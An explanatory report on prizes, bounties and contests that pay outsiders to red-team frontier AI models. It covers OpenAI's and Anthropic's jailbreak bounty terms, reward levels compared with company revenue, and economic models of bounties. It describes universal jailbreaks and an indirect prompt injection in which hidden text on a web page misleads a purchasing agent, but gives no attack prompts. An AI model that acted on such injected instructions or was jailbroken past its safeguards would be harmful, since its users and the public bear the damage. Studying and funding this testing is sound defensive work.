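# Prizes and Bounties for Outside Red-Teaming of Frontier AI Models: Costs and Benefits

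## How developers pay outsiders to attack their models

Companies that build frontier AI models pay outsiders to attack those models and report what they find. Since July, OpenAI has offered $50,000, up from $25,000, for a way past the biology safeguards on its frontier models, starting with GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, 2026). Testers apply with their name, affiliation and experience, and OpenAI chooses among them.

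To win, a tester has to produce a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets the model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which covered the previous model, required one prompt to get answers to all five biosafety questions in a fresh chat without triggering automated moderation. The first person to do this would receive the full reward, and OpenAI could choose to pay smaller sums for partial success.

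OpenAI pays for a working attack and the tester's silence about it. The tester signs a non-disclosure agreement that covers every prompt, answer and finding, so the company can work on a fix before the technique spreads. OpenAI also learns something if nobody wins, but how much depends on how many people tried and how hard they tried. Outsiders can't see either.

### The basic terms

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its flaws. For example, a bakery might ask friends to try to get secret recipes out of its customer chatbot. The aim can be wider than breaking a rule. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes testers who found that a voice model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. Prize programmes, which pay outsiders for the flaws they find, mostly have the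 narrower aim of breaking a particular safeguard.

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. The bakery could train its chatbot to refuse requests for recipes. It could also add a classifier, a separate model that screens messages and blocks those that seem to request a recipe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses both methods on its Fable 5 model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when the cybersecurity classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to a less capable model.

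A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should refuse. A narrow jailbreak works for only one such request, while a universal one works for all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered more for universal jailbreaks. The first person to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single prompt would earn $25,000, while the first team to get answers to the same ten with several prompts would earn $10,000.

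The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect prompt injection, where someone else hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent (a model that can browse, buy or send things for its user) will later read. For example, a hidden line on a flour supplier's page might make a bakery's agent order forty sacks instead of four. OpenAI (2026) pays for reports of such attacks through a public Safety Bug Bounty that it opened in March, but leaves jailbreaks to private programmes like the one for biology.

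### Four ways to buy testing

A developer that wants outside testing can offer a bounty, sponsor a contest, sign a contract or give researchers free access. The main economic difference is who bears the loss when the testing finds nothing.

A bounty is a standing offer of payment for each flaw that meets published conditions. The tester carries the risk, because someone who spends a hundred hours without finding a qualifying flaw earns nothing. Bounties also generally don't reward someone who rediscovers a known flaw, according to a table of programme designs from the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, reproduced in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025).

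Contests run for a limited time with a fixed prize pool, and their rules determine who bears the financial risk. If judges rank the entries, the sponsor pays out the whole pool even when the best entry is weak, and each tester risks earning nothing if others do better. Twitter ran a one-week contest like this in 2021 on bias in its image-cropping software, with $7,000 split among five winners. If the prize goes only to the first person to pass a set target, the sponsor may keep its money and the testers may go unpaid, as with a bounty. OpenAI's biology bounty partly works this way, because its GPT-5.5 terms promised the full reward only to the first success.

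Under a contract, the developer pays experts or a specialist firm whether or not they find anything. It risks paying for a search that finds nothing, but it can decide what gets tested and insist on records. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI tells its outside red-teamers to document their prompts, the model's outputs and how risky they judge each output to be. The company can then turn those records into automated tests for later models. A developer therefore gets more from a contracted campaign that finds no serious flaw than from a bounty that attracts no reports, because the campaign still produces a list of what people tried.

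With free access, the developer supplies the model and somebody else pays the tester. The researcher, or whoever funds the researcher, bears the risk of finding nothing. Anthropic's 2026 commitments to US government evaluators are a generous version, with early access to models and their safeguards, a computing allocation, and Anthropic engineers to work alongside the testers. Access can be a kind of payment, because people who see a model early may gain a lead in research or business. Ahmad and colleagues list this potential unfair advantage among the drawbacks of red-teaming.

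### The life of a report

Real programmes mix these arrangements. For example, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays bounties and gives participants free access. Anthropic has described the programme in enough detail to trace how it handles one report from start to finish.

Testers fill in an application form, which Anthropic's staff review, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may tell people that they take part, but they need permission to discuss the test questions, the classifiers or any jailbreak, including one that Anthropic has already fixed. The invitation comes through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organisations. In a trial for the US Department of Defense, HackerOne subcontracted a background-check firm, sorted the incoming reports and handled the payouts, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in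 Department of Defense Websites*.

Platforms charge fees on top of the rewards, and figures from Vendr, a broker that helps companies buy software, suggest that the fees can be about as large as the rewards. Vendr puts the yearly fees for a HackerOne programme with report-sorting included at $100,000 to $250,000 or more, and a typical budget for rewards at $75,000 to $300,000. Vendr has a commercial interest in these numbers, and they describe ordinary software programmes, so a large AI developer may well pay a different amount.

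An accepted tester receives a set of harmful biology questions and free use of a model that runs behind the same classifiers as Anthropic's latest public model. Anthropic pays for the computing, and the tester contributes the time. The value of any finding depends partly on which version is tested. Ahmad and colleagues point out that later changes may make flaws found in an early version irrelevant, while testing the released product shows the real safeguards but only after users already have it.

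If an attack seems to work, the tester submits a report, and staff triage it by checking whether the flaw is valid, new and serious. Triage can be slow, partly because staff also have to review duplicates and poor reports. Missing details can cause delays too. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and drew on consultations with 49 experts. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its exact version, how the tester accessed it, and the tester's location. Most forms ask only for the model's name, or leave the rest to free text.

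Anthropic grades biology jailbreaks by how detailed and accurate the extracted answers are, using an internal rubric that testers can't see. It pays up to $35,000 on a sliding scale, at its sole discretion.

Anthropic has been more open about cybersecurity, and published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks in 2026. Assessors score how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which assessors may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first criterion gets level 0 regardless of its other scores. In one of Anthropic's worked examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but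 would score zero today because every scanner detects it. The scale guides how urgently a developer should respond and doesn't set rewards, but it shows why two testers with equally clever attacks might deserve very different rewards.

Payment follows, and then the repair. Anthropic may keep, use and publish whatever the tester submitted, indefinitely. The costs along the way grow with quite different things:

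| Cost | Who bears it | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Developer | Number and grade of valid flaws |
| Platform fee | Developer | A yearly charge, due even if nobody finds a flaw |
| Model access | Developer | Number of testers and how heavily they use the model |
| Staff time | Developer | Applications and reports, including the invalid ones |
| Repair | Developer and its users | Flaws confirmed, plus side effects of the fix |
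| Unpaid hours | Testers | Attempts that win nothing |

A developer pays for rewards and repairs only when somebody succeeds in attacking the model. It pays the programme's other costs even if nobody succeeds, so a developer's claim that it pays only for results is true only of the prize money.

### How a model flaw differs from a software bug

Bounties developed in the software industry, and they suit software bugs well. Suppose a bakery's website gives a refund to anyone who enters -1 as the number of cakes to order. An engineer can reproduce the fault every time and fix it by changing a line of code, without affecting honest customers.

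A jailbreak may work only some of the time, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Attackers can make up for a low success rate by trying repeatedly. If a jailbreak works three times in ten and the tries are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success. Chance also makes reports harder to judge. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time. If a flaw's true success rate is exactly half, staff who test it ten times have about a 17% chance of seeing three or fewer successes, and might reject a valid report.

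A tester who has found one phrasing of a jailbreak can often find another, so a fix that blocks only the reported text does little. Some variants also work on other companies' models. Longpre and colleagues note that universal flaws can affect many systems, and that developers don't by default pass on the reports they receive. If the tester has signed a non-disclosure agreement with one developer, the others may never learn of the problem.

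Fixing a reported weakness also takes work and can make a model refuse more harmless requests. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Some of this is deliberate, since Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic can loosen a filter later, as it did with Fable 5's biology classifier, which now blocks many fewer harmless questions than it did at launch. But that takes more work, and until it is done, users have more of their harmless requests refused.

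For a while, OpenAI did not pay for jailbreaks at all. The earlier terms of its security bounty excluded model safety issues because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The biology bounty instead pays for passing a fixed test of five questions with one prompt. This makes it much easier to decide who has won, but it doesn't make the flaw easier to fix.

OpenAI's top reward for a conventional security flaw is now $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), far higher than the jailbreak reward. A flaw that engineers can close for good may be worth more to OpenAI, but the gap could just as well reflect what skilled security researchers can earn elsewhere.

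### From software bounties to model-safety bounties

Google and other technology firms paid hackers to report software flaws well before companies like Starbucks and General Motors did (Fortune, 2017). The Department of Defense's trial of such a bounty cost $150,000, and the department estimated that a comparable audit by an outside firm would have cost more than $1 million, according to the U.S. Digital Service. In 2018 two articles proposed bounties for bias in AI systems. Twitter ran the first in 2021, and by late 2024 Kucenko and colleagues could find only five, all of them contests with prize pools between $7,000 and $24,000. OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023, with a maximum of $20,000 (Fortune, 2023). In August 2024 Anthropic, which already had a small invitation-only programme for model safety, announced a bounty for universal jailbreaks. *Expanding our model safety bug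 bounty program* offered testers up to $15,000 for breaking a safeguard before its public release. The following year Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for breaking another unreleased system, and OpenAI began its own series with *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), a ten-question challenge for a version of ChatGPT that can act on a user's behalf. Both companies have since made their biology bounties permanent.

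## What the programmes offer, and how that compares with developers' income

A tester's potential earnings depend mostly on the kind of flaw. OpenAI pays at most $7,500 for a way to hijack one of its agents, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, compared with $50,000 for a biology jailbreak and $172,000 for a software flaw. Anthropic announced a programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks without naming a sum.

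Both companies have raised their rewards over time. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced the largest increase, from $20,000 to $100,000 for the most serious security flaws. OpenAI did not raise its biology reward until July 2026. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000, the same as the ChatGPT agent bounty two months earlier.

The table lists both companies' bounties by date. NDA stands for non-disclosure agreement, and "first finder" means only the first person to succeed gets the full reward.

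| Date | Programme and target | Top reward | Access | NDA | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | Anthropic: unreleased safeguards against weapons and cyber misuse | $15,000 | Invitation | Not mentioned | Each new universal jailbreak |
| Mar 2025 | OpenAI: software security | $100,000 | Public | Not mentioned | Each valid flaw, by severity |
| May 2025 | Anthropic: unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 | Invitation | Not mentioned | Each verified universal jailbreak |
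| Jul 2025 | OpenAI: biology and chemistry safeguards, ChatGPT agent | $25,000 | Application or invitation | Yes | First finder; $10,000 for the first team to use several prompts |
| Sep 2025 | OpenAI: the same safeguards, GPT-5 | $25,000 | Application or invitation | Yes | As in July 2025 |
| Mar 2026 | Anthropic: biology classifiers on its latest model | $35,000 | Application | Yes | Each new universal jailbreak, on a sliding scale |
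| Mar 2026 | OpenAI: agent hijacking, leaks, account abuse | $7,500, per Quinn | Public | Not mentioned | Each valid flaw |
| Apr 2026 | OpenAI: biology safeguards, GPT-5.5 | $25,000 | Application or invitation | Yes | First finder |
| Jul 2026 | OpenAI: biology safeguards, GPT-5.6 onwards | $50,000 | Application | Yes | Universal jailbreaks; number of winners not stated |
| Jul 2026 | Anthropic: cyber safeguards, Fable 5 | Not stated | Through HackerOne | Not mentioned | Not stated |
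| Nov 2026 | OpenAI: software security, per Pogorelec | $172,000 with bonuses | Public | Not mentioned | Each valid flaw, by severity and report quality |

### One reward, several tests

OpenAI kept its biology reward at $25,000 for a year but changed the task. The September 2025 terms added a requirement that the prompt not trigger moderation. By April 2026 OpenAI had cut the ten questions to five, dropped the $10,000 second prize and restricted the test to GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, its desktop app for coding. Having fewer questions may have made the task easier, but the safeguards may also have become harder to beat, so outsiders can't tell from the reward alone whether OpenAI was paying more or less for a given amount of work.

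In July 2026 the reward rose to $50,000 for both GPT-5.6 and the older GPT-5.5, whose testing ended on 27 July. Someone who broke GPT-5.5 in June could have doubled the reward by waiting until 9 July to report it, at the risk that another tester would claim it first. A developer that often raises its rewards may teach testers to wait. OpenAI reduced that temptation when it raised its security rewards in November. Pogorelec reports that it promised to apply the new rates to reports still awaiting a bounty and to top up bounties from the previous 30 days.

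### First finder or every finder

Under the April 2026 terms, OpenAI would pay the full reward only to the first person who broke the safeguards, even if others later did so in different ways. This limits what OpenAI can owe, but it gives someone who finds a second technique little financial reason to report it. OpenAI would presumably want to know about both techniques, since a fix for one may not stop the other.

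Paying only the first finder also makes the search less attractive as more people join. Suppose ten testers each have an independent one-in-ten chance of finding a different universal jailbreak, and the reward is $25,000. If only the first finder gets paid, there is a 65% chance that somebody wins, and each tester earns about $1,600 on average. If everyone with a new technique gets paid, the average is $2,500. With fifty testers, the average falls to about $500 under the first-finder rule but stays at $2,500 under the other. Real testers don't have equal or independent chances, but more competition still lowers the average reward under the first-finder rule.

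Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak, so testers aren't racing for a single prize. They still compete, because a technique that somebody has already reported is no longer new. Anthropic's total cost is also less predictable. If twenty people each found a new technique and earned the $35,000 maximum, it would owe $700,000, though the sliding scale would probably reduce that. Anthropic's maximum is hard to compare with OpenAI's $50,000 prize, because the first tester to pass OpenAI's test knows what the payment will be, while a tester who beats Anthropic's classifiers doesn't know until the jailbreak is graded.

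It isn't clear whether OpenAI still pays only the first finder. The three earlier sets of terms all included the word "first", but the July 2026 announcement, which mentions "the reward for a universal jailbreak", does not. OpenAI may have dropped the restriction or just shortened the text.

### Anthropic's rewards rose as the target narrowed

Anthropic's August 2024 bounty covered high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The May 2025 bounty left out cybersecurity, and the March 2026 terms cover only biology. A tester can now earn more than twice the 2024 maximum for a technique that works in fewer areas.

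Anthropic's first two programmes covered unreleased safeguards, while the current one covers the live system. Anthropic also runs occasional side programmes for classifiers it hopes to launch. OpenAI's two biology bounties of 2025 also covered models that people were already using. Testing of ChatGPT agent began on 29 July 2025, twelve days after OpenAI announced the bounty and said the model was already deployed.

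Anthropic says the current programme also aims to check whether its monitoring detects attacks and to give people one proper channel for reporting jailbreaks already circulating in public. Failed attempts have some value to Anthropic because staff can check whether the monitors detected them, but the tester earns nothing for them.

Some secondary sites have the dates wrong. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Bug Bounty for AI Safety Defenses*, a summary on a security news aggregator, puts the $25,000 bounty in May 2026, which would suggest that Anthropic's rewards had fallen from $35,000 within two months. However, Anthropic reported in an update to its own page, dated 22 May 2025, that the programme had ended and that participants were moving on to test Claude Opus 4.

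### Whether the newest models are covered

Anthropic's biology terms are designed to cover new releases, because they refer to its latest system rather than a named model. But the announcement of its cybersecurity programme names only Fable 5. Anthropic has since released at least one more model, Opus 5.5 in September, and a tester would have to check the HackerOne page to see whether that model is covered before spending time on it.

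OpenAI says it will tell the researchers in its biology programme about changes in scope, but those researchers have signed non-disclosure agreements. The public therefore can't tell from the announcement whether a model released since July is open to testing. This makes it harder to judge a particular model, because a large reward for breaking older safeguards is little evidence of how well the current ones work.

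### Rewards for hijacked agents and cyber jailbreaks

OpenAI's public safety bounty covers more than its biology programme but pays much smaller rewards. It pays for reports of hijacked agents, model answers that leak proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and ways around OpenAI's account bans and its checks against automated use. It won't pay for getting the model to use rude language or to repeat something anyone could find with a search engine. It may also consider flaws outside the listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

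Quinn reports that OpenAI paid for two flaws in the programme's first few days, at an average of $500. That is a fifteenth of the maximum, but two early payments are too few to show what OpenAI typically pays for a hijacking flaw.

Anthropic's draft severity scale is the best clue to what it might value in cyber jailbreaks. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Suppose, purely for illustration, that rewards were proportional to severity, with $35,000 for the top level and a factor of four between levels. The next level down would earn $8,750, then about $2,200, and the lowest paid level about $550. A programme with a high maximum could therefore still pay most of its winners very little.

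A tester also has to know what counts as a break, because Anthropic doesn't try to block everything to do with hacking. Fable 5's safeguards should allow debugging, applying patches and analysing known malware, but should block writing ransomware. Some work, such as breaking into a client's network with permission, falls between these because attackers and defenders both do it. Anthropic means to block this work too until it can limit access to people it trusts. It includes bug-bounty work in this group, so Fable 5 may refuse to help an independent researcher hunt for flaws in OpenAI's software.

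Anthropic also pays for reports of ordinary software flaws. It has closed its old disclosure programme and now sends all such reports to its bug bounty, according to its notice on HackerOne (Anthropic, 2026). Quinn notes that Google and Microsoft have expanded their bounties to include AI and outside open-source code that affects their cloud services.

### Security flaws can earn more, but most earn little

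OpenAI's security bounty is the clearest case of a large headline figure. The $172,000 maximum is illustrative, and OpenAI hasn't paid it to anyone yet, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. The calculation in Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* starts from $100,000 for an exceptional flaw, multiplies it by 1.30 because the affected feature is new and by 1.15 for a high-quality report, then adds a loyalty bonus for top-tier researchers. The total is $171,925, which implies a loyalty multiplier of 1.15.

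The base reward for an exceptional flaw was already $100,000 before November, so the increase in the top reward comes entirely from bonuses. Rewards for less extreme flaws rose by a larger proportion. In OpenAI's example, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, which is the new $30,000 maximum for an ordinary critical flaw with the same three multipliers applied. Even without bonuses, the reward would be more than four times what it was.

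Among safety flaws, a universal biology jailbreak pays $50,000, which is more than the $30,000 base reward for an ordinary critical security flaw and nearly as much as one that earns every bonus. Only an exceptional security flaw clearly pays more. Hijacking an agent, however, pays at most $7,500, a quarter of that base reward.

Actual payments have been far below the maximum. Quinn found that by spring 2026 OpenAI had rewarded 417 security flaws, with an average payment of $590.95 over the previous three months. OpenAI probably didn't pay its $100,000 maximum in those months. With one payment of that size, it would have needed about 170 rewarded reports to bring the average that low, even if the other 169 earned almost nothing, and it had rewarded only about 200 in the whole of the previous year.

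Severity grading explains some of this. According to Punto Informatico, a flaw that exposes users' messages, for example, could earn the full $100,000, but a firm called Parameter Labs got $5,000 for one that let it read private chats. The two flaws may have differed a lot in how easily an attacker could use them. Still, the $5,000 is a better guide than the maximum for a tester deciding whether to spend a month on OpenAI's software.

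OpenAI has also used temporary offers to steer testers towards particular flaws. From 26 March to 30 April 2025, it paid $400 to $13,000 for certain flaws that let users reach data they shouldn't, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). The loyalty tiers and campaign bonuses of November 2026 are similar but ongoing. OpenAI has announced no such bonuses for biology jailbreaks.

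### Contest prize pools

Contests have also grown. Gray Swan, an AI security company founded by computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University, runs the best-known series. It reports that its first contest, in autumn 2024, had $40,000 in prizes and 631 participants. That averages about $63 per participant.

In spring 2025, sponsorship from Google DeepMind and Anthropic raised the prize pool for a red-teaming contest on AI agents to $170,000, according to Gray Swan's *Google DeepMind and Anthropic Join as Agent Red-Teaming Challenge Sponsors*. Gray Swan (2025) also lists OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute as supporters, and the UK institute and the US AI Safety Institute as judges.

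Gray Swan announced its latest contest, with a prize pool of $300,000, on 20 October 2026. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes the sponsors only as "leading AI labs", so it doesn't show which developers are paying or how much each contributed. The same page lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the users of Gray Swan's security platform. The company therefore has a commercial reason to keep the labs happy, as well as a reason to advertise large prizes.

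Gray Swan calls this the "largest-ever prize pool", which can only be true within some narrower category. In 2025 OpenAI ran a contest with a $500,000 pool on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, according to a list by Snyk, a software security company. Testers looked for new flaws in gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so the findings would mostly help with later models.

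A contest pool isn't directly comparable with a bounty because the organisers must divide it among winners. The $500,000 pool was ten times OpenAI's current biology reward, but a typical winner may have received less than $50,000. Sponsors benefit from contests because several developers can share the cost, as they did with the $170,000 pool.

### How much the developers earn and spend

Better figures on developers' finances have recently come out. Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic had to publish a prospectus, which sets out a company's accounts and risks for investors. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from what it tells investors and from press reports.

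| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Compute and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Over $8 billion | $7.33 billion |
| Anthropic, Jan–Jun 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.69 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Anthropic, Jul–Sep 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | About $5 billion |
| OpenAI, Apr–Jun 2026 | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion | Not published |
| OpenAI, Jul–Sep 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | Not published |

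Anthropic's figures for 2025 come from Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, which was based on a pre-publication version of the prospectus. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* gives the revenue, operating loss and compute spending for the first half of 2026, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) gives the third-quarter revenue and computing costs. OpenAI's third-quarter results and both of its quarterly losses are unaudited and come from Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, which was based on investor documents. Auditors check the annual accounts in a US prospectus but normally don't fully audit the quarterly and half-yearly ones, so all the 2026 figures deserve some caution.

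Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 is of little use for this comparison, because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The charge arose because Anthropic had issued notes that investors can swap for shares, and those notes became more valuable as the company did. The charge used no cash, and Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

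OpenAI's losses are closer to what most people mean by losing money. They are also adjusted, which usually means leaving out some costs, such as shares given to staff. By its own adjusted measure, Anthropic made a $1.6 billion profit in the first half of the year, so the difference between the two companies is even larger than it appears in the table.

### How many seconds of revenue is a reward?

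Journalists often quote a run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year. This figure can vary widely depending on how a company counts its sales. OpenAI first gave investors a run rate near $70 billion for September 2026, then one of almost $50 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the higher number mainly came from an attempt to match Anthropic's accounting. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon as its own revenue, and OpenAI doesn't.

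OpenAI takes in revenue equal to its $50,000 biology reward in less than a minute. At a run rate of $50 billion a year, or roughly $1,590 a second, this takes about 32 seconds. At $70 billion a year it takes about 23 seconds, and at the pace of the $10 billion that OpenAI reported for the third quarter, about 40 seconds.

Paying the full $50,000 reward every week for a year would cost OpenAI $2.6 million, or about 27 minutes of revenue at the $50 billion annual rate. OpenAI makes a loss, but cancelling the programme would barely reduce it, since $50,000 is about 36 seconds of its third-quarter operating loss.

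Anthropic has raised its top reward twice, but its revenue has grown much faster. The table shows each top reward as the number of seconds the company needed to take in that much revenue, based on its average revenue at around that time. The 2024 revenue is estimated from Reuters' report that revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, and the early 2026 revenue is the half-year total minus the second quarter.

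| Reward | Revenue used | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000, August 2024 | About $380 million in 2024 | 21 minutes |
| $25,000, May 2025 | $1.16 billion in Jan–Jun 2025 | 6 minutes |
| $35,000, March 2026 | $4.7 billion in Jan–Mar 2026 | 58 seconds |
| $35,000, still offered | $16.96 billion in Jul–Sep 2026 | 16 seconds |

If the reward had grown as fast as Anthropic's revenue since 2024, it would now be more than $2.5 million. This doesn't mean it should be that high, because a hundredfold rise in revenue doesn't make a jailbreak a hundred times harder to find, and what testers could earn elsewhere hasn't risen that fast either. A jailbreak may be able to cause more harm now that the models are more capable and have more users, but revenue is a poor measure of that increase.

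Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so $35,000 would have covered about one minute of that spending. The company's commitments for future years come to about $900.9 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026).

Anthropic estimated in the prospectus that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers the company later found to be breaking its usage policies, Nolan reports. That would be $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion of first-half revenue. Many of those violations were probably much milder than a biology jailbreak, and most may have involved no jailbreak at all. But the sum suggests that stricter enforcement could cost Anthropic far more in lost sales than it pays in bounty rewards.

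### What affordability doesn't settle

These ratios show that the developers could afford much larger rewards, but not that larger rewards would lead testers to find more flaws. Testers compare a reward with their other options, not with the developer's income.

Someone who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere and expects a serious attempt to take 200 hours would give up $20,000 in income. With a $25,000 reward, the attempt makes financial sense only if the chance of winning is above 80%, and with $50,000, only if it is above 40%. Doubling the reward could therefore change this person's decision, and the extra expense would be very small for OpenAI. It would make no difference to someone who puts their chance at 5%, or to someone who would take part for free because they enjoy it.

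Selecting testers can also limit the effect of a higher reward. OpenAI and Anthropic both choose who may test their biology safeguards, so a higher reward can attract more applicants without increasing the number of testers. If few people have both the biology knowledge and the skill to attack models, accepting more applicants may mostly add weaker testers. A bigger prize could still persuade existing testers to try for longer, which is probably the more important effect in an invited group.

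Higher rewards can also attract more bad reports. Clubic notes that curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable reports, many of them produced with AI. A developer with billions in revenue can hire more staff to check reports than a small open-source project can, but dividing the prize by revenue leaves out the cost of that extra checking. The evidence discussed later, from a bounty that raised its rewards, is a better guide to whether the extra money is worth it.

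Revenue also can't show whether the money would do more good elsewhere. OpenAI might learn more by spending another $50,000 on contracted experts or on automated tests. It has also paid for outside research in advance. OpenAI says its cybersecurity grant programme had received over a thousand applications and funded 28 projects by March 2025. Because a grant pays for work even if it finds nothing, it suits research too slow or uncertain to attempt in the hope of a prize.

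### What the companies don't publish

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how much their current biology bounties have paid in total, how many valid reports they have received, or how much it costs to staff them. They also don't publish an overall budget for safety testing. Without these figures, outsiders can't work out the cost of each flaw found.

More is public about the security bounty, enough to estimate roughly what it has paid. If all 417 rewarded flaws had earned the $590.95 average that Quinn found for one quarter, OpenAI would have paid about $246,000 over three years, which is under three minutes of revenue at the $50 billion run rate. The true total could be well above that if other quarters included a few large rewards.

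Gray Swan had awarded more than $300,000 in prizes through its contests by the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2025, according to its *DEF CON 33*. That total excludes any sponsorship fees from developers and the cost of running the models and judging the entries.

Staff time may well be the largest missing cost. *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*, published by TechRadar, reports that OpenAI once asked a quarter of its developers to set aside time to find and fix security weaknesses. If 500 people each spent one day on this, at an assumed cost of $1,500 a day, it cost $750,000, as much as fifteen full biology rewards. Checking jailbreak reports takes fewer people, but they need biology expertise. The platform also charges a fee, and even Vendr's lowest estimate of it would be twice the biology reward.

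The lack of a safety budget figure is harder to work around. Anthropic's prospectus gives its compute spending, but that covers training models and serving customers as well as safety experiments, so it doesn't show how much the company spends on testing. If Anthropic spends $10 million a year on outside testing, one $35,000 reward is a minor expense. If it spends $200,000, the same reward is more than a sixth of the budget, and doubling the reward would mean giving up some other kind of test.

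## What economic models say about paying for flaws

Economic models treat a bounty as a gamble for the tester and a way for the developer to buy search effort. They can show which way a change in the rules should push each side, but they are much less reliable on the size of the effect, because nobody has measured most of their inputs.

### What a tester can expect to earn

Suppose a developer offers a prize of V to the first person who breaks a safeguard. If n equally good testers each spend h hours trying, and p is the chance that at least one of them succeeds, each tester's expected pay is pV/(nh) an hour.

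If 100 testers each spent 40 hours on OpenAI's $50,000 biology reward, and there were a 30% chance that somebody won, OpenAI would pay an average of $15,000 for 4,000 hours of work, or $3.75 an hour. These inputs are guesses, but even 20 testers with the same overall chance of a win would average just $18.75 an hour.

If everyone insisted on $100 an hour, $15,000 would pay for 150 hours, the work of fewer than four testers. The other 96 need a different reason to enter. Some may think they are much better than average. A tester who wants $100 an hour needs an 8% chance of winning, about 27 times the average tester's 0.3%. A few people may be that good, but others will enter because they wrongly believe they are. Someone who needs only two hours to adapt an attack from earlier work can expect $75 an hour even at average odds. Others may enter out of curiosity or in the hope of a job.

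The developer gets 4,000 hours of testing at an expected cost of $15,000, which seems cheap, though many testers may try the same things because they can't see each other's attempts. The developer also can't easily tell how many of the hours came from experts.

Testers gain more from a rule that pays every valid finder when the safeguards are weak. If the 100 testers succeed or fail independently and there is a 30% chance that at least one succeeds, paying every valid finder raises expected pay only from $3.75 to about $4.45 an hour, because there would rarely be a second winner. If weaker safeguards raise that chance to 95%, expected pay rises from about $12 to $37. The rule therefore costs the developer little extra when its safeguards are strong and much more when they are weak, which is also when it most needs to hear about several techniques.

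### A race between testers and attackers

The tester's formula leaves out criminals, who may be looking for the same flaw. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models the competition between testers and criminals to find flaws in ordinary software. The model has a developer and three groups who search for flaws. Expert testers can find both serious and minor flaws, and other testers can find only minor ones. Attackers look only for serious flaws, because minor ones would earn them very little.

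The developer moves first, choosing when to release the software and announcing one bounty for serious flaws and another for minor ones. The testers and attackers see these choices and decide how hard to search. They search harder when the reward is larger or a flaw is more likely to remain, and less hard when they have more rivals. The developer can predict these reactions and takes them into account when it sets its bounties.

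Only the first person to find a serious flaw gains anything. A tester who comes first gets the bounty and some reputation, while an attacker who comes first makes money from a breach. If everyone searches equally hard they have equal chances, and anyone who searches harder than the others improves their odds. Leaving out minor flaws, the developer's expected profit is

R − K × A × L − K × (1 − A) × V

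where R is what the product earns, K is the chance that a serious flaw remains at release, A is the chance that an attacker finds it first, L is what a breach costs the developer, and V is the bounty.

A higher bounty makes expert testers search harder, so attackers find flaws first less often. In the main version of the model, the bounty doesn't change how hard attackers search, because their effort depends on what they could steal. The best bounty rises by 50 cents for each extra dollar that a breach would cost the developer, and falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar that a better reputation is worth to testers.

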